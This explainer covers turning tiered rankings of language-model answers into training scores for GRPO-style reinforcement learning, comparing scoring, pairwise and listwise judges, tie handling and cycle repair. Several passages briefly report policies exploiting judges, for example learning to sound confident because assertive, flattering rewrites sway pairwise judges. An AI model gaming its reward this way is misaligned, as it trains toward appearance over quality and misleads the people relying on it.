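# Turning rankings with ties into training scores for policy-gradient learning

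## What a policy update needs from a ranking

Policy-gradient learning trains a model, called the policy, on feedback about its own outputs. The model produces an answer, the answer receives a score for its quality, and a training step adjusts the model's parameters to make that answer more or less likely. Developers of large language models use such methods late in training to turn a text predictor into an assistant or a solver of mathematical problems. Scoring is easy in mathematics because a verifier (a rule that marks an answer correct or incorrect) can give 1 or 0. No such rule exists for a summary, a letter or a piece of advice. Ranking several answers of this kind is often easier than scoring each one, but a training step multiplies by a number, so the ranks must first be converted into usable scores.

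Suppose a user asks a model to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue, and the model writes four answers, A to D. A judge, either a person or another language model, ranks A first, B and C tied for second, and D last. Each answer needs a numerical score before training can start.

### The policy gradient and GRPO

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, builds the whole family of methods on one relation, which for a complete answer reads:

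$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, θ the model's parameters, and π(y | x) the probability that the model gives this answer to this prompt. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. A is the advantage, a number that multiplies this direction, and it is the only part of the update that depends on the judge's opinion. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero means that the answer does not affect the update. Doubling the advantage doubles the answer's contribution to the update.

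A trainer can subtract the same amount, called a baseline, from the reward of every answer to a prompt without changing the average update. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so an equal push on every answer, weighted by its probability, has no net effect. A good baseline reduces the noise in each update, which is large when there are few samples per prompt.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, gets its baseline from a second model that learns to predict rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model from the company DeepSeek, dropped the second model and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the policy writes K answers, which form the group. Each answer i gets a reward r, and its advantage is

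$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

Standardisation subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four answers have rewards 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token of an answer receives the whole answer's advantage. The group mean includes each answer's own reward, so it strictly breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the answer it applies to. This only changes the scale. As Lambert shows, subtracting the group mean is the same as subtracting the mean of the *other* answers and multiplying the result by (K−1)/K, which is 3/4 in a group of four.

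GRPO also takes over PPO's limit on how far one batch of answers may move the model. For each token it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where ρ is the token's present probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling, and ε is a small constant such as 0.2. The ratio ρ starts at 1 and drifts as the trainer takes further steps on the same batch. If the advantage is positive, the gradient vanishes once ρ exceeds 1+ε; if it is negative, the gradient vanishes once ρ falls below 1−ε. Everywhere else the step is an ordinary policy-gradient step.

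The sign of the advantage determines which limit applies, so a score with a misplaced zero also leads to the wrong limit. The clip restrains how far probabilities move but does not cap the advantage, so within the permitted range an advantage five times too large gives a gradient five times too large. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64 answers per question and made only one policy update per round of sampling, so ρ was still 1 and the clip had no effect. The original objective also penalizes drift from a reference model, but many implementations set the penalty's weight to zero, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), a theoretical study of training with verifiers.

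### Tiers

A ranking with ties is an ordered list of tiers, where each tier is a set of answers that the judge ranks as equal. Every answer belongs to exactly one tier. The ranking in the example is {A}, {B, C}, {D}. Any answer is above, below or level with any other, and these relations must be consistent: if A is above B, and B is level with C, then A is above C. The three tiers therefore determine how the answers compare in all six pairs. Four answers can be ranked in 24 ways without ties and in 75 ways if ties are allowed.

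The ranking contains only the order of the four answers. It doesn't show whether A is slightly or much better than B, or whether D is bad or only the worst of several good answers. The gaps between the final scores come from the choice of formula.

### Why place numbers fail as rewards

The places themselves (1 for A, 2 for B and C, 3 for D) can't be used as scores, because a low place is good and the policy gradient strengthens whatever has the higher number. Standardising them gives a sensible scale but leaves the order reversed. The numbers 1, 2, 2, 3 have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.71, so GRPO would give A an advantage of −1.41 and D an advantage of 1.41, and the model would learn to write like D.

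Counting from the bottom gives better answers larger numbers. D gets 1, A gets 4, and B and C, which share places 2 and 3, get 2.5 each. But every number is now positive, with a mean of 2.5. Suppose a toy model has 100 possible answers, all equally likely, with one adjustable score per answer that sets its probability. If the trainer uses the numbers as they are, a step on the four sampled answers raises A's score by 3.9 units, B's and C's by 2.4 and D's by 0.9, and lowers each of the other 96 by 0.1. D, the worst answer in the group, becomes more likely merely because the model happened to sample it. This effect averages out over very many steps, by the argument about baselines, but in any one step it is noise, and a real language model will never sample most of its possible answers. Subtracting the mean changes the numbers to 1.5, 0, 0 and −1.5. The step then raises A's score, lowers D's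 and leaves the other 98 unchanged.

Even after their mean is subtracted, place numbers cover a wider range in larger groups, from −1.5 to 1.5 in a group of four and from −7.5 to 7.5 in a group of sixteen. GRPO averages over the answers in a group, so a larger group should give a steadier estimate of the same update. With place numbers, going from four answers to sixteen makes the update five times as large on average, as if the learning rate had been raised.

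Full standardisation cancels the effect of a wrong mean or scale, because shifting all rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change the standardised advantages. It would be unwise to rely on this, because Dr. GRPO, a variant Lambert describes, subtracts the mean but skips the division, so the dependence on group size returns. Dividing by the standard deviation also has side effects.

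### Four requirements

A usable conversion from tiers to numbers therefore has to meet four conditions.

1. An answer in a higher tier gets a higher score than an answer in a lower tier.
2. Answers in the same tier get the same score.
3. Scores stay within fixed limits and sum to zero over the group.
4. A given score stands for the same relative standing in every group, whatever the group's size.

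Order and equality come from the judge, so a formula that breaks either one trains the policy on something the judge never expressed. The limits and the zero sum come from the optimiser, for the reasons above. Comparability matters because one training step pools many prompts. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which trains on ranks instead of reward values, used 128 prompts with 8 answers each per step. If some prompts have scores on a wider scale than others, they dominate the sum, even though nobody chose to give them more weight.

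The scores are comparable only in a narrow sense. The best of four bad answers gets the same score as the best of four excellent ones, because a ranking within one group contains no information about how good the answers are overall, and no formula can recover that information from the ranking.

One conversion that meets all four conditions is the centred score. It is calculated by counting the answers that a given answer beats, adding half the number it ties with, dividing the total by K−1 and subtracting 0.5. The answers in the example score 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Other conversions also meet the conditions, which don't specify how far apart neighbouring tiers should be, and the formulas in use differ in this spacing.

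### Where rank-based scores come from

The idea of scoring by rank goes back to voting. In 1435, Nicholas of Cusa proposed that voters rank the candidates and that each candidate collect points according to place. Jean-Charles de Borda devised the system again in 1770, and it is named after him. In its modern form, a candidate gets one point for every rival placed lower on a ballot, so four candidates get 3, 2, 1 and 0. Borda himself started from 1 at the bottom, and he observed that the starting value does not matter as long as every voter ranks everyone. The starting value also does not affect a policy gradient on average, but it does affect a single step, as the toy model showed. A larger difference is that an election uses the totals only to find a winner, whereas a training step depends on the size of every score.

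The usual treatment of ties comes from statistics. Rank tests, such as the one Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945, give tied observations the average of the places they jointly occupy, which is why B and C each received 2.5. The places 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4 sum to 10, just as 1, 2, 3 and 4 do. Ties therefore don't change the mean, and subtracting the same constant centres every group of a given size. The places 1, 2, 2 and 3 sum to 8, so they would need a different constant.

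Ranks became training signals in evolution strategies, which optimise by drawing random variations of a solution, measuring how well each one does (its fitness), and moving towards the better ones. Their update has the same form as the policy gradient, a number times the gradient of a log-probability. In *Natural Evolution Strategies*, Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011) replaced the fitness in that product with a value that depends only on rank. They called this fitness shaping and traced it to their own 2008 work. They wanted the algorithm to behave identically under any transformation of the fitness that preserves order.

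Standardised advantages can change even when the ranking does not. If the reward of the best answer in the earlier example rises from 0.9 to 100 while the others stay at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the standardised advantages become 1.73, −0.57, −0.57 and −0.58. The middle answers now score almost as low as the worst one, whereas rank-based scores would be unchanged. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used a rank transformation for this reason in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots. They reported that it removed the influence of outliers and made the search less likely to get stuck early in a poor local optimum.

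Wierstra and colleagues used a steep curve that rewards the top of the list and gives the whole bottom end the same value. They also required the absolute values to sum to 1, to keep the choice of curve separate from the learning rate. In their experience, the exact curve had "not been crucial to performance" as long as it followed rank. That observation comes from practice in black-box optimisation and is weak evidence for any particular spacing in a language model. Later practice often uses a straight line. The libraries estorch and lagom spread the ranks evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) gives a similar formula in its appendix, rank/N − 0.5, with ranks from 1 to N. Dividing by N moves the mean from 0 to 1/(2N), which is 0.125 for four answers.

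Researchers have since used rank-based advantages to train language models. Choi and colleagues keep GRPO's objective and replace the standardised advantages with evenly spaced values from 2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, compares each attempt with its rivals, scoring 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and averages the scores. The table applies these formulas to a ranking with A first, B and C tied, and D last. For formulas with no rule for ties, B comes before C in the sorted list, but this order is arbitrary.

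| Formula | A | B | C | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place, 1 = best | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Average place from the bottom | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Wierstra and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.02 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.125 |
| estorch | 0.5 | 0.17 | −0.17 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Choi and colleagues | 2 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −2 | 0 |
| Yu | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
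| Centred score | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The formulas without a rule for ties give B and C different scores, although the judge ranked them equal. This seldom matters in the formulas' original settings, because two measured returns, or two outputs of a learned reward model, are rarely exactly equal. But a judge who sorts answers into tiers routinely produces ties, and the arbitrary order in which tied answers are sorted then affects the training signal. Yu's formula avoids this because a tie adds zero to both answers' scores, and the resulting scores are exactly twice the centred score.

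## Choosing between scoring answers, comparing pairs and ranking the group

The ranking {A}, {B, C}, {D} is one of several forms a judge's opinion of four answers can take. In pointwise judging, the judge sees one answer at a time and gives it a score, for example from 0 to 10. In pairwise judging, it sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In listwise judging, it sees the whole group and sorts it into tiers. All three can produce a ranking with ties, because a trainer can sort the answers by pointwise score or by number of pairwise wins. The choice of format affects how much work the judging takes, how many mistakes the judge makes, and how much information remains beyond the order.

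### Calls and context length

Judging a group of K answers takes K calls if the judge scores each answer, K(K−1)/2 if it compares every pair, and one if it ranks the whole group. Judges often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so careful trainers make each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a study of training with language models as judges, describes doing this for every pair, which takes K(K−1) calls. Ranking the group in two orders takes two calls.

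The table shows how many tokens (word pieces) each method uses to judge eight answers of 1,000 tokens each to a 200-token prompt, with the answers presented in only one order. The counts exclude the judge's instructions and written reasoning.

| | Scoring | Comparing pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 8 | 28 | 1 |
| Tokens read per call | 1,200 | 2,200 | 8,200 |
| Tokens read in total | 9,600 | 61,600 | 8,200 |
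| Result | a number per answer | a verdict per pair | ordered tiers |

Scoring and ranking require reading about the same amount of text, but a ranking judge has to fit all of it in one context. With sixteen answers of 5,000 tokens each, that context exceeds 80,000 tokens. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, trained a ranking judge for machine translation on groups of two to four candidates, and they warn that its accuracy may fall in much larger groups. They also point out that one joint judgment takes less compute than several separate ones if the judge writes out its reasoning each time. A conventional reward model, which outputs a score without writing any text, takes even less.

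Pairwise verdicts can contradict each other in a cycle, as when a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found such inconsistencies in 10.8% of samples with a Llama 3 judge of 8 billion parameters and in 7.6% with one of 70 billion. An ordered list of tiers can't contain a cycle, but the order of A and B may still depend on which other answers are in the group. They also had the judges rank A and B together with either C or D. With the larger judge, replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B in 7.1% of samples when the replaced answer came last in the prompt and in 13.5% when it came first. With the smaller judge, the figures were 10.5% and 17.0%.

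### Accuracy

Yu tested all three formats on the same 2,046 short text descriptions of flights in LunarLander, a simulation in which a program must land a craft gently between two flags. Each description covers a flight from a given moment to its end. The judges saw the descriptions in groups, which contain 6,792 pairs in total. The judges were two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. They scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked each group with ties allowed, and compared some pairs directly. The correct order came from the simulator's own reward. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge put in the right order, with a tie counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

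| Judge | Scoring | Ranking | Direct comparison | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 0.571 | 0.643 | 0.652 | 47% |
| Flash | 0.553 | 0.657 | 0.660 | 50% |

Ranking beat scoring by 7.2 points for the weaker judge and 10.5 points for the stronger one, both well outside the margin of error. Ranking and direct comparison performed about equally, although direct comparison covered only 823 of the pairs. The gap between scoring and comparing widened with the stronger judge, although Yu had predicted it would narrow. Flash gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of all pairs had equal scores, while its rankings tied only 2.7% of pairs.

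Ties account for a large part of the difference. Each tie counts as half a point, so the scores must have put about 63% of the untied pairs in the right order for Flash-Lite and 61% for Flash. Flash's rankings were right on about 66% of their untied pairs. Scoring seems to lose accuracy both because it often produces ties and because it orders the remaining pairs somewhat less accurately, even though those pairs were probably the easier ones. In training, a tied pair adds no false signal, but it doesn't teach the policy which answer is better.

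No format did much better than chance on nearly equal pairs. Some apparent errors come from the simulator's reward, which gives no landing bonus to a craft that stands still on the ground with its engines firing slightly. The judges' instructions didn't mention this. When only one of two flights ended in a crash, the rankings were always right.

These judges were small and fast, did little reasoning, and read about simulated flights. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap with stronger judges that reasoned at length about translations. For each pair of candidates, they checked whether the judge's verdict (better, worse or equal) matched the reference ranking, which came mostly from human ratings. The average in the table covers six test sets, including a challenge set of idioms, slang and specialist terms in which the judge must tell an expert's translation from a machine's.

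| Judge | Average, scored separately | Average, judged together | Challenge set, scored separately | Challenge set, judged together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.2% | 70.1% | 51.3% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.7% | 67.7% | 47.2% | 81.8% |
| Yang and colleagues' trained 7B judges | 48.6% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 73.9% |
| Random choice | 40.0% | 40.0% | 44.7% | 44.7% |

A Chinese sign announcing a discount of "seven-five" means that customers pay 75% of the price. DeepSeek-R1 gave full marks to both "75% off" and "25% off" when it scored them separately. When it scored them together, it identified the conflict between the numbers and gave "75% off" a 1 and "25% off" a 10.

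This measure penalizes ties more than Yu's does, because a tie gets no credit when the reference ranking separates the two candidates. Separate scoring produces many such ties. Gemini gave 28% to 64% of translations the maximum score, depending on the test set. But the stricter rule can't explain the whole gap. Even if all of Gemini's failures on the challenge set were ties and each got half a point, separate scoring would reach 75.6%, far below 88.9%.

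Yang and colleagues then used their judges as rewards for training a translation model. With the judge that scored separately, the model began to write English when asked for other languages. An independent language model rated its translations from English into seven languages, and the rating fell from 65.7 to 8.2 out of 100. With the joint judge, it rose to 83.9. But the separate scorer was also the least accurate judge in the study, and training with an older automatic metric that scores each translation against a human reference raised the rating to 82.0. So separate scoring doesn't ruin training if the judge has something reliable to compare each answer with.

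### Where comparison misleads

Tripathi and colleagues found weaknesses in direct comparison. They took pairs of answers where a judge already preferred one and rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, without changing its content. The rewriting reversed about 35% of preferences in direct comparison but only 9% when the judge scored each answer separately. They also gave judges pairs of answers that followed formatting instructions equally well. Judges who scored the answers separately gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but judges who compared them directly declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties.

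An insensitive scale could produce the same stability, since a judge that gives every answer a 7 never changes its score. To check for this, the researchers compared a compliant answer with one that broke one or more instructions. Separate scoring and direct comparison both usually identified the better answer. When the worse answer sounded assertive, separate scoring stayed about as accurate, but direct comparison became much less accurate, especially if the answer broke only one or two instructions. The judges were open models from 2024, and the test took their verdicts from the probabilities of the answer options without letting them reason first. An assertive tone may affect newer judges less.

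These results are compatible with Yu's and Yang's. The instructions in this test included using three paragraphs or certain keywords, which a judge can check without a second answer. In translation, a second version can reveal an error that nobody would suspect in the first. Distraction matters more in training than in a one-off evaluation, because a policy that earns more reward for sounding confident will learn to do so.

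### Repeatability

A useful judge also gives the same verdict when asked again. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) measured this in *Prioritizing the Best*, using 500 prompts with eight answers each. They calculated the rewards four times with the same judge, the open model gpt-oss-20b, which either scored every answer from 0 to 1 or ranked the correct answers. They converted the rankings to centred scores. The average variance of an answer's reward across the four repeats was 0.026 for scoring and 0.016 for ranking.

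Both scales are one unit wide, but that isn't enough to make the two variances comparable. The judge ranked only answers that a verifier had marked correct. All others received a constant 0, as did every answer in a group with fewer than two correct ones. A constant has no variance, so these answers lower the average variance if the average includes them. In that case, if fewer than 62% (0.016 divided by 0.026) of the answers received a reward from a ranking, the ranked rewards varied more than the scores. That is quite possible, since the model solved 49% of the problems in the researchers' test sets before training, although the problems in this experiment may have been easier.

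The variance across repeats also depends on how widely the rewards are spread. Ranking eight answers in random order would produce a variance of 0.107, and ranking two at random would produce 0.25. A judge that gave every answer 0.8 would have zero variance but be useless. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, a fairer measure would divide the variation across repeats by the variation between different answers to the same prompt.

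The two judges also had different instructions. Only the ranking judge saw the reference answer, and only that judge was told to treat equivalent solutions as tied. The lower variance therefore reflects the whole reward procedure of Jia and colleagues, which also gave the better training results, and can't be attributed to ranking alone. Yu tested stability by presenting each group in two orders. The stronger judge's rankings had a consistency of 0.87 across the two orders and the weaker judge's 0.74, so it is worth ranking each group in a second order, particularly with a weak judge.

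### What scores preserve

Unlike a ranking, scores can preserve how much better one answer is than another and how good the group is overall. In an example from Yu, one option always earns 0, while another earns 1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise, an average of −1.1. The second option wins 90% of comparisons, so training on comparisons favours it even though it is worse on average. The same problem would arise with a chatbot whose advice is usually slightly better than the alternative but occasionally dangerous.

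A trainer who wants scores for their magnitudes needs an optimiser that preserves those magnitudes. Yu ran a similar task with five options, where one option won most comparisons but had a lower average reward than another. Training on comparisons failed to choose the option with the highest average in all 20 runs. GRPO with the actual rewards also failed in all 20, because it divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks the rare large loss. Subtracting the mean without dividing led to the right choice in all 20 runs.

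Scores that are comparable across prompts are also of limited use in GRPO, because it subtracts the group's mean score and so removes the group's overall level from the update. A trainer can still use that level to drop prompts on which every answer fails, or to see whether the policy is improving. Yang and colleagues list the lack of an overall level as a weakness of their ranking judge.

Scoring works well when each answer can be right or wrong on its own. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a judge with 32 billion parameters marked individual solutions to problems whose answers a simple rule can't check. It had no reference answers, but it had been trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Training a small model on these marks raised its average score in five mathematics competitions from 35.2% to 43.4%. Training with the best conventional reward model in the same experiment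 raised it to 36.1%. Ties aren't a problem in such a task, because two correct solutions deserve the same mark.

### Scores trained from comparisons

A trainer can also use comparisons to train the judge and then have it give scores. The classic way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each answer a score s and sets the probability that A beats B to

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

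*IRPO* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to judges that write a critique before scoring. Its training data are pairs of answers for which people had stated a clear preference. The judge scores each answer several times without seeing the other. A score for the preferred answer gets a reward of 1 if it is higher than the rejected answer's median score, and −1 otherwise. A score for the rejected answer gets 1 if it is lower than the preferred answer's median. In an earlier version, the reward grew with the margin, and the judge ended up giving mostly 0s and 10s.

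This training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four sets of benchmarks from 71.8% to 75.1%. Combining eight scores per answer raised it to 78.7%, partly because single scores had tied on 11.6% of the pairs. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, the combined scores reached 79.1%, slightly more than the best pairwise judge in the comparison. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can ignore style, they reached 83.6%, compared with 90.3% for the best pairwise judge.

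Song and colleagues favour scoring answers mainly because it takes fewer judge calls. In a training run with eight answers per prompt, their method needed 8 calls, while a rival method that compared each answer with four others needed 32. The policy trained with their scores did slightly better on two sets of exam questions, 57.3% against 56.4% and 43.3% against 41.0%. However, they took the rival's results from its own paper, so differences in the training set-up could explain margins this small. The saving in calls also depends on scoring each answer only once. Scoring each answer eight times takes 64 calls for a group of eight, more than the 56 needed to compare every pair in both orders. It takes fewer calls than comparing every pair only in groups of ten or more.

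Training on comparisons also improves small judges. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) concerns a judge that must assess each step as it occurs, with nothing to compare it with. Adding pairs built from the same examples to the judge's training data raised its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight, by 2.5 points to 90.4.

But a score trained this way isn't automatically comparable across prompts. Adding 2 points to both answers in a pair leaves their difference unchanged, so the judge can be generous on one prompt and strict on another without changing the Bradley–Terry model's predictions. The same is true of the reward that Song and colleagues used. Only the descriptions of score ranges in their judge's instructions fix the scale.

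### Training without magnitudes

Yu also measured what training loses when it uses only comparisons, using simulated control tasks such as landing a craft or making a robot run. The comparisons came from the simulator's true rewards, so they contained no judging errors. One method was told only which of two attempts went better from a given moment onwards, while GRPO and PPO received the rewards themselves. The table shows average final rewards over ten runs.

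| Task | Method using actual rewards | Comparisons only | Actual rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | GRPO | 262 | 252 | equivalent |
| Hopper | GRPO | 1,881 | 1,914 | inconclusive |
| HalfCheetah | GRPO | 1,481 | 1,622 | inconclusive |
| Acrobot | GRPO | −128 | −129 | inconclusive |
| LunarLander, longer run | PPO | 262 | 235 | comparisons better |
| Hopper, longer run | PPO | 2,057 | 1,978 | inconclusive |
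| HalfCheetah | PPO | 1,481 | 4,488 | comparisons worse |

Yu counted two methods as equivalent if they differed by less than a tenth of GRPO's improvement over random behaviour. The methods met this criterion only on LunarLander. Results on the other tasks varied so much between runs that a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

On HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged robot learns to run, training on comparisons reached a third of PPO's reward. The loss of reward magnitudes is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because GRPO used the actual rewards and did little better. PPO also uses a model that predicts rewards, which helps distinguish a good action from a lucky situation. When Yu added a similar model trained on comparisons, the reward rose to 2,196, still less than half of PPO's.

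### When each format is the better choice

Ranking the whole group is the best starting point when quality is a matter of degree and all the answers fit comfortably into the judge's context. It was clearly more accurate than scoring in both direct tests, and it needs only one call, or two if the judge also ranks the answers in reverse order. The trainer should use groups no larger than those on which the judge is known to be accurate. The prompt should explicitly allow ties and name the features of style that the judge must ignore, although instructions to ignore style didn't protect the judges tested by Tripathi and colleagues.

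Scoring is better when the judge can check each answer against a fixed standard, such as a list of requirements or a reference solution. It is also more practical for very long answers and large groups, and it is the only one of the three methods that can show whether a whole group is unacceptable. If rare disasters matter more than frequent small gains, a trainer needs scores and an optimiser that preserves their size. A judge trained on comparisons is a good candidate for scoring. If its scores tie too often, averaging a few per answer helps, as long as the extra calls don't use up the compute that scoring saves.

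Comparing pairs makes sense for small groups, or when the judge can handle two long answers but not eight. Three answers need three calls, and direct comparison was as accurate as ranking in Yu's test. Sixteen answers need 120 calls, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. At that size, trainers usually compare only some of the pairs, for example in a tournament or against a common anchor answer.

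## Building one ranking from many comparisons

In the simplest case, one call to a judge ranks the whole group of answers. But a judge's verdicts may change between calls, conflict with another judge's, or form a cycle when answers are compared in pairs, and some groups are too large for one prompt. The trainer then has to merge partial or conflicting verdicts before scoring the answers, and the choice of method can change whether an answer's score is positive or negative.

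### Repeated votes and presentation order

Asking the same judge again helps only if its verdict can change between calls. At temperature zero, which removes randomness from the model's choice of words, an identical prompt gives practically the same verdict every time. The trainer therefore has to sample the judge's reasoning at a temperature above zero, change the order of the answers, or do both.

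Repeating a comparison in a fixed order averages out random variation but not position bias. Suppose a judge prefers A to B in 80% of calls when A comes first and in 40% when A comes second. Eight calls with A first give A 6.4 votes on average, and eight with A second give 3.2, so the winner usually depends on the order. Four calls in each order give A 4.8 votes on average, which correctly indicates a slight preference for A.

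The trainer can then count the majority as a win or keep the share of votes. Counting the majority gives 5–3 and 8–0 the same score, while vote shares give the winner 0.625 points for 5–3 and 1 point for 8–0. A judge that chose at random would still produce a majority in 73% of eight-vote comparisons, so a narrow majority is weak evidence. The other 27% would be 4–4 ties, which an odd number of votes avoids.

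### Pairwise wins and cycles in RRC

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) works with generative reward models, judges that write an analysis of two answers before naming the better one. Trainers usually have such a judge compare each sampled answer with one reference answer and use the probability of the verdict as the reward. After a written analysis, that probability tends to be close to 0 or 1. In a related judge that rated answers one at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

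RRC uses only the verdicts. Its basic version has four steps:

1. The policy writes eight answers, and the judge compares all 28 pairs. A program decides at random which answer of a pair comes first.
2. In the more expensive variant, the judge compares each pair eight times and the majority wins.
3. That variant also removes cycles, so that the verdicts fit a single order.
4. Each answer's reward is 0.1 times the number of answers below it, and GRPO standardises these rewards as usual.

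The third step approximates John Kemeny's 1959 voting rule, which picks the order that agrees with the most votes. Finding this order becomes very slow for large groups, so RRC instead starts with the pair that has the largest vote margin, fixes its order, and adds any other orderings that follow logically. It then moves to the next-largest margin and ignores any verdict that contradicts the order so far. Voting theorists call this procedure ranked pairs.

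Suppose A beats B 7–1, B beats C 6–2, C beats A 5–3, and all three beat D 8–0. The program first places D at the bottom, then A above B, then B above C. These placements put A above C, so the program discards C's 5–3 win over A. The resulting order, A, B, C, D, is also the Kemeny order and agrees with 40 of the 48 votes. The table shows the centred scores from three ways of using the same votes.

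| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count majority wins | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | −0.5 |
| Remove the cycle, then score the order | 0.5 | 0.167 | −0.167 | −0.5 |
| Average the vote shares | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.5 |

Removing the cycle makes C's score negative, so training would make C less likely, even though C won as many votes as B. Counting majority wins gives A, B and C equal scores. Using vote shares puts A slightly ahead, which seems the fairest reading of the votes.

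### Whether to repair cycles

Cycles are fairly rare in small groups. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several language models compare all pairs in groups of four answers and found cycles in 5% to 9% of the groups. Random verdicts without ties would produce cycles in 62.5%. Larger groups offer more opportunities for cycles, since eight answers contain 56 sets of three, compared with 4 sets for four answers. A low cycle rate doesn't prove that a judge is good, because a judge can avoid cycles by declaring ties. Changing the prompt reduced one judge's cycle rate from 6.7% to 2.3%, but its accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.8%.

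The repair method ranks the answers by wins minus losses and deletes every verdict that contradicts that ranking. Each answer's score is its remaining wins minus remaining losses, so a deleted verdict has the same effect as a tie. In a three-way cycle, all three answers have equal records, so which verdict is deleted depends on the order in which the program happens to list the answers.

With this repair, a model trained with GRPO scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 51.6 using plain win rates. Each score is an average of five runs. The gain is small and somewhat uncertain, at about two standard errors, but the repair takes less than a millisecond per group. Reversing the suspect verdicts instead of deleting them gave 51.0.

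Liu and colleagues also warn that some cycles are genuine. One answer may be more accurate, another clearer and a third more complete, so a judge that responds to the most obvious difference in each pair can produce a cycle without misjudging any pair. Vote shares are a sensible default because they turn a cycle into a tie or near-tie. Repairing the cycle is more useful when a later step needs a strict order.

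### Fixed anchors

In RRC's other version, a fixed reference model generates several answers to each prompt before training, called anchors. The judge compares every sampled answer with every anchor, but never compares sampled answers with each other. An answer's reward is 0.1 times the number of anchors it beats.

Comparing each of K answers with n anchors takes K × n comparisons, which is fewer than comparing all pairs only if n is less than (K−1)/2. For eight answers, that means at most three anchors. Wang and colleagues used eight in their main experiments, which took 64 comparisons instead of 28. For sixteen answers, four anchors would take 64 comparisons instead of 120.

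Because anchors stay fixed, the average number beaten also shows whether the policy is improving, which a ranking within the group can't show. But eight anchors allow only nine different scores, and once every sampled answer beats every anchor, the scores are all equal and the group provides no training signal. Replacing the anchors before that happens prevents this. RRC counts a 4–4 vote as a win over the anchor, but half a point would be more accurate.

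### How much of RRC's gain comes from ranking

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on AlpacaEval2, where a language model compares the trained model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's. The table shows the win rates with a judge that also has 8 billion parameters. The group size, the number of anchors and the number of votes determine the number of calls.

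| Reward | Judge calls per group | Training time | AlpacaEval2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of beating one reference | 8 | 10.5 hours | 35.8% |
| All pairs, one vote | 28 | 13.2 hours | 38.7% |
| All pairs, eight votes, cycles removed | 224 | 15.2 hours | 40.0% |
| Eight anchors, one vote | 64 | 10.6 hours | 39.4% |
| Eight anchors, eight votes | 512 | 11.8 hours | 41.3% |

Replacing the probability with wins against anchors accounts for 3.6 points of the 5.5-point gain from 35.8% to 41.3%, and the eight votes account for the other 1.9. With all pairs, the corresponding gains are 2.9 and 1.3 points. On ArenaHardV2, a harder benchmark, the anchors raised the win rate from 7.8% to 11.0%, and the extra votes added only 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues say training with anchors was faster because the anchors were written in advance, but that doesn't explain how 512 calls took less time than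 28.

The ranking rewards also used more calls than the probability reward. To check whether this explained the gain, the researchers gave the older method the same number, using a judge with 3 billion parameters. It reached 32.8% with majority votes and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, compared with 36.4% for all pairs and 35.8% for anchors, so extra calls alone don't explain the gain. However, the older method used them all for comparisons with one reference answer, while the ranking methods used seven or eight different opponents. The variety of opponents may matter as much as the switch from probabilities to wins.

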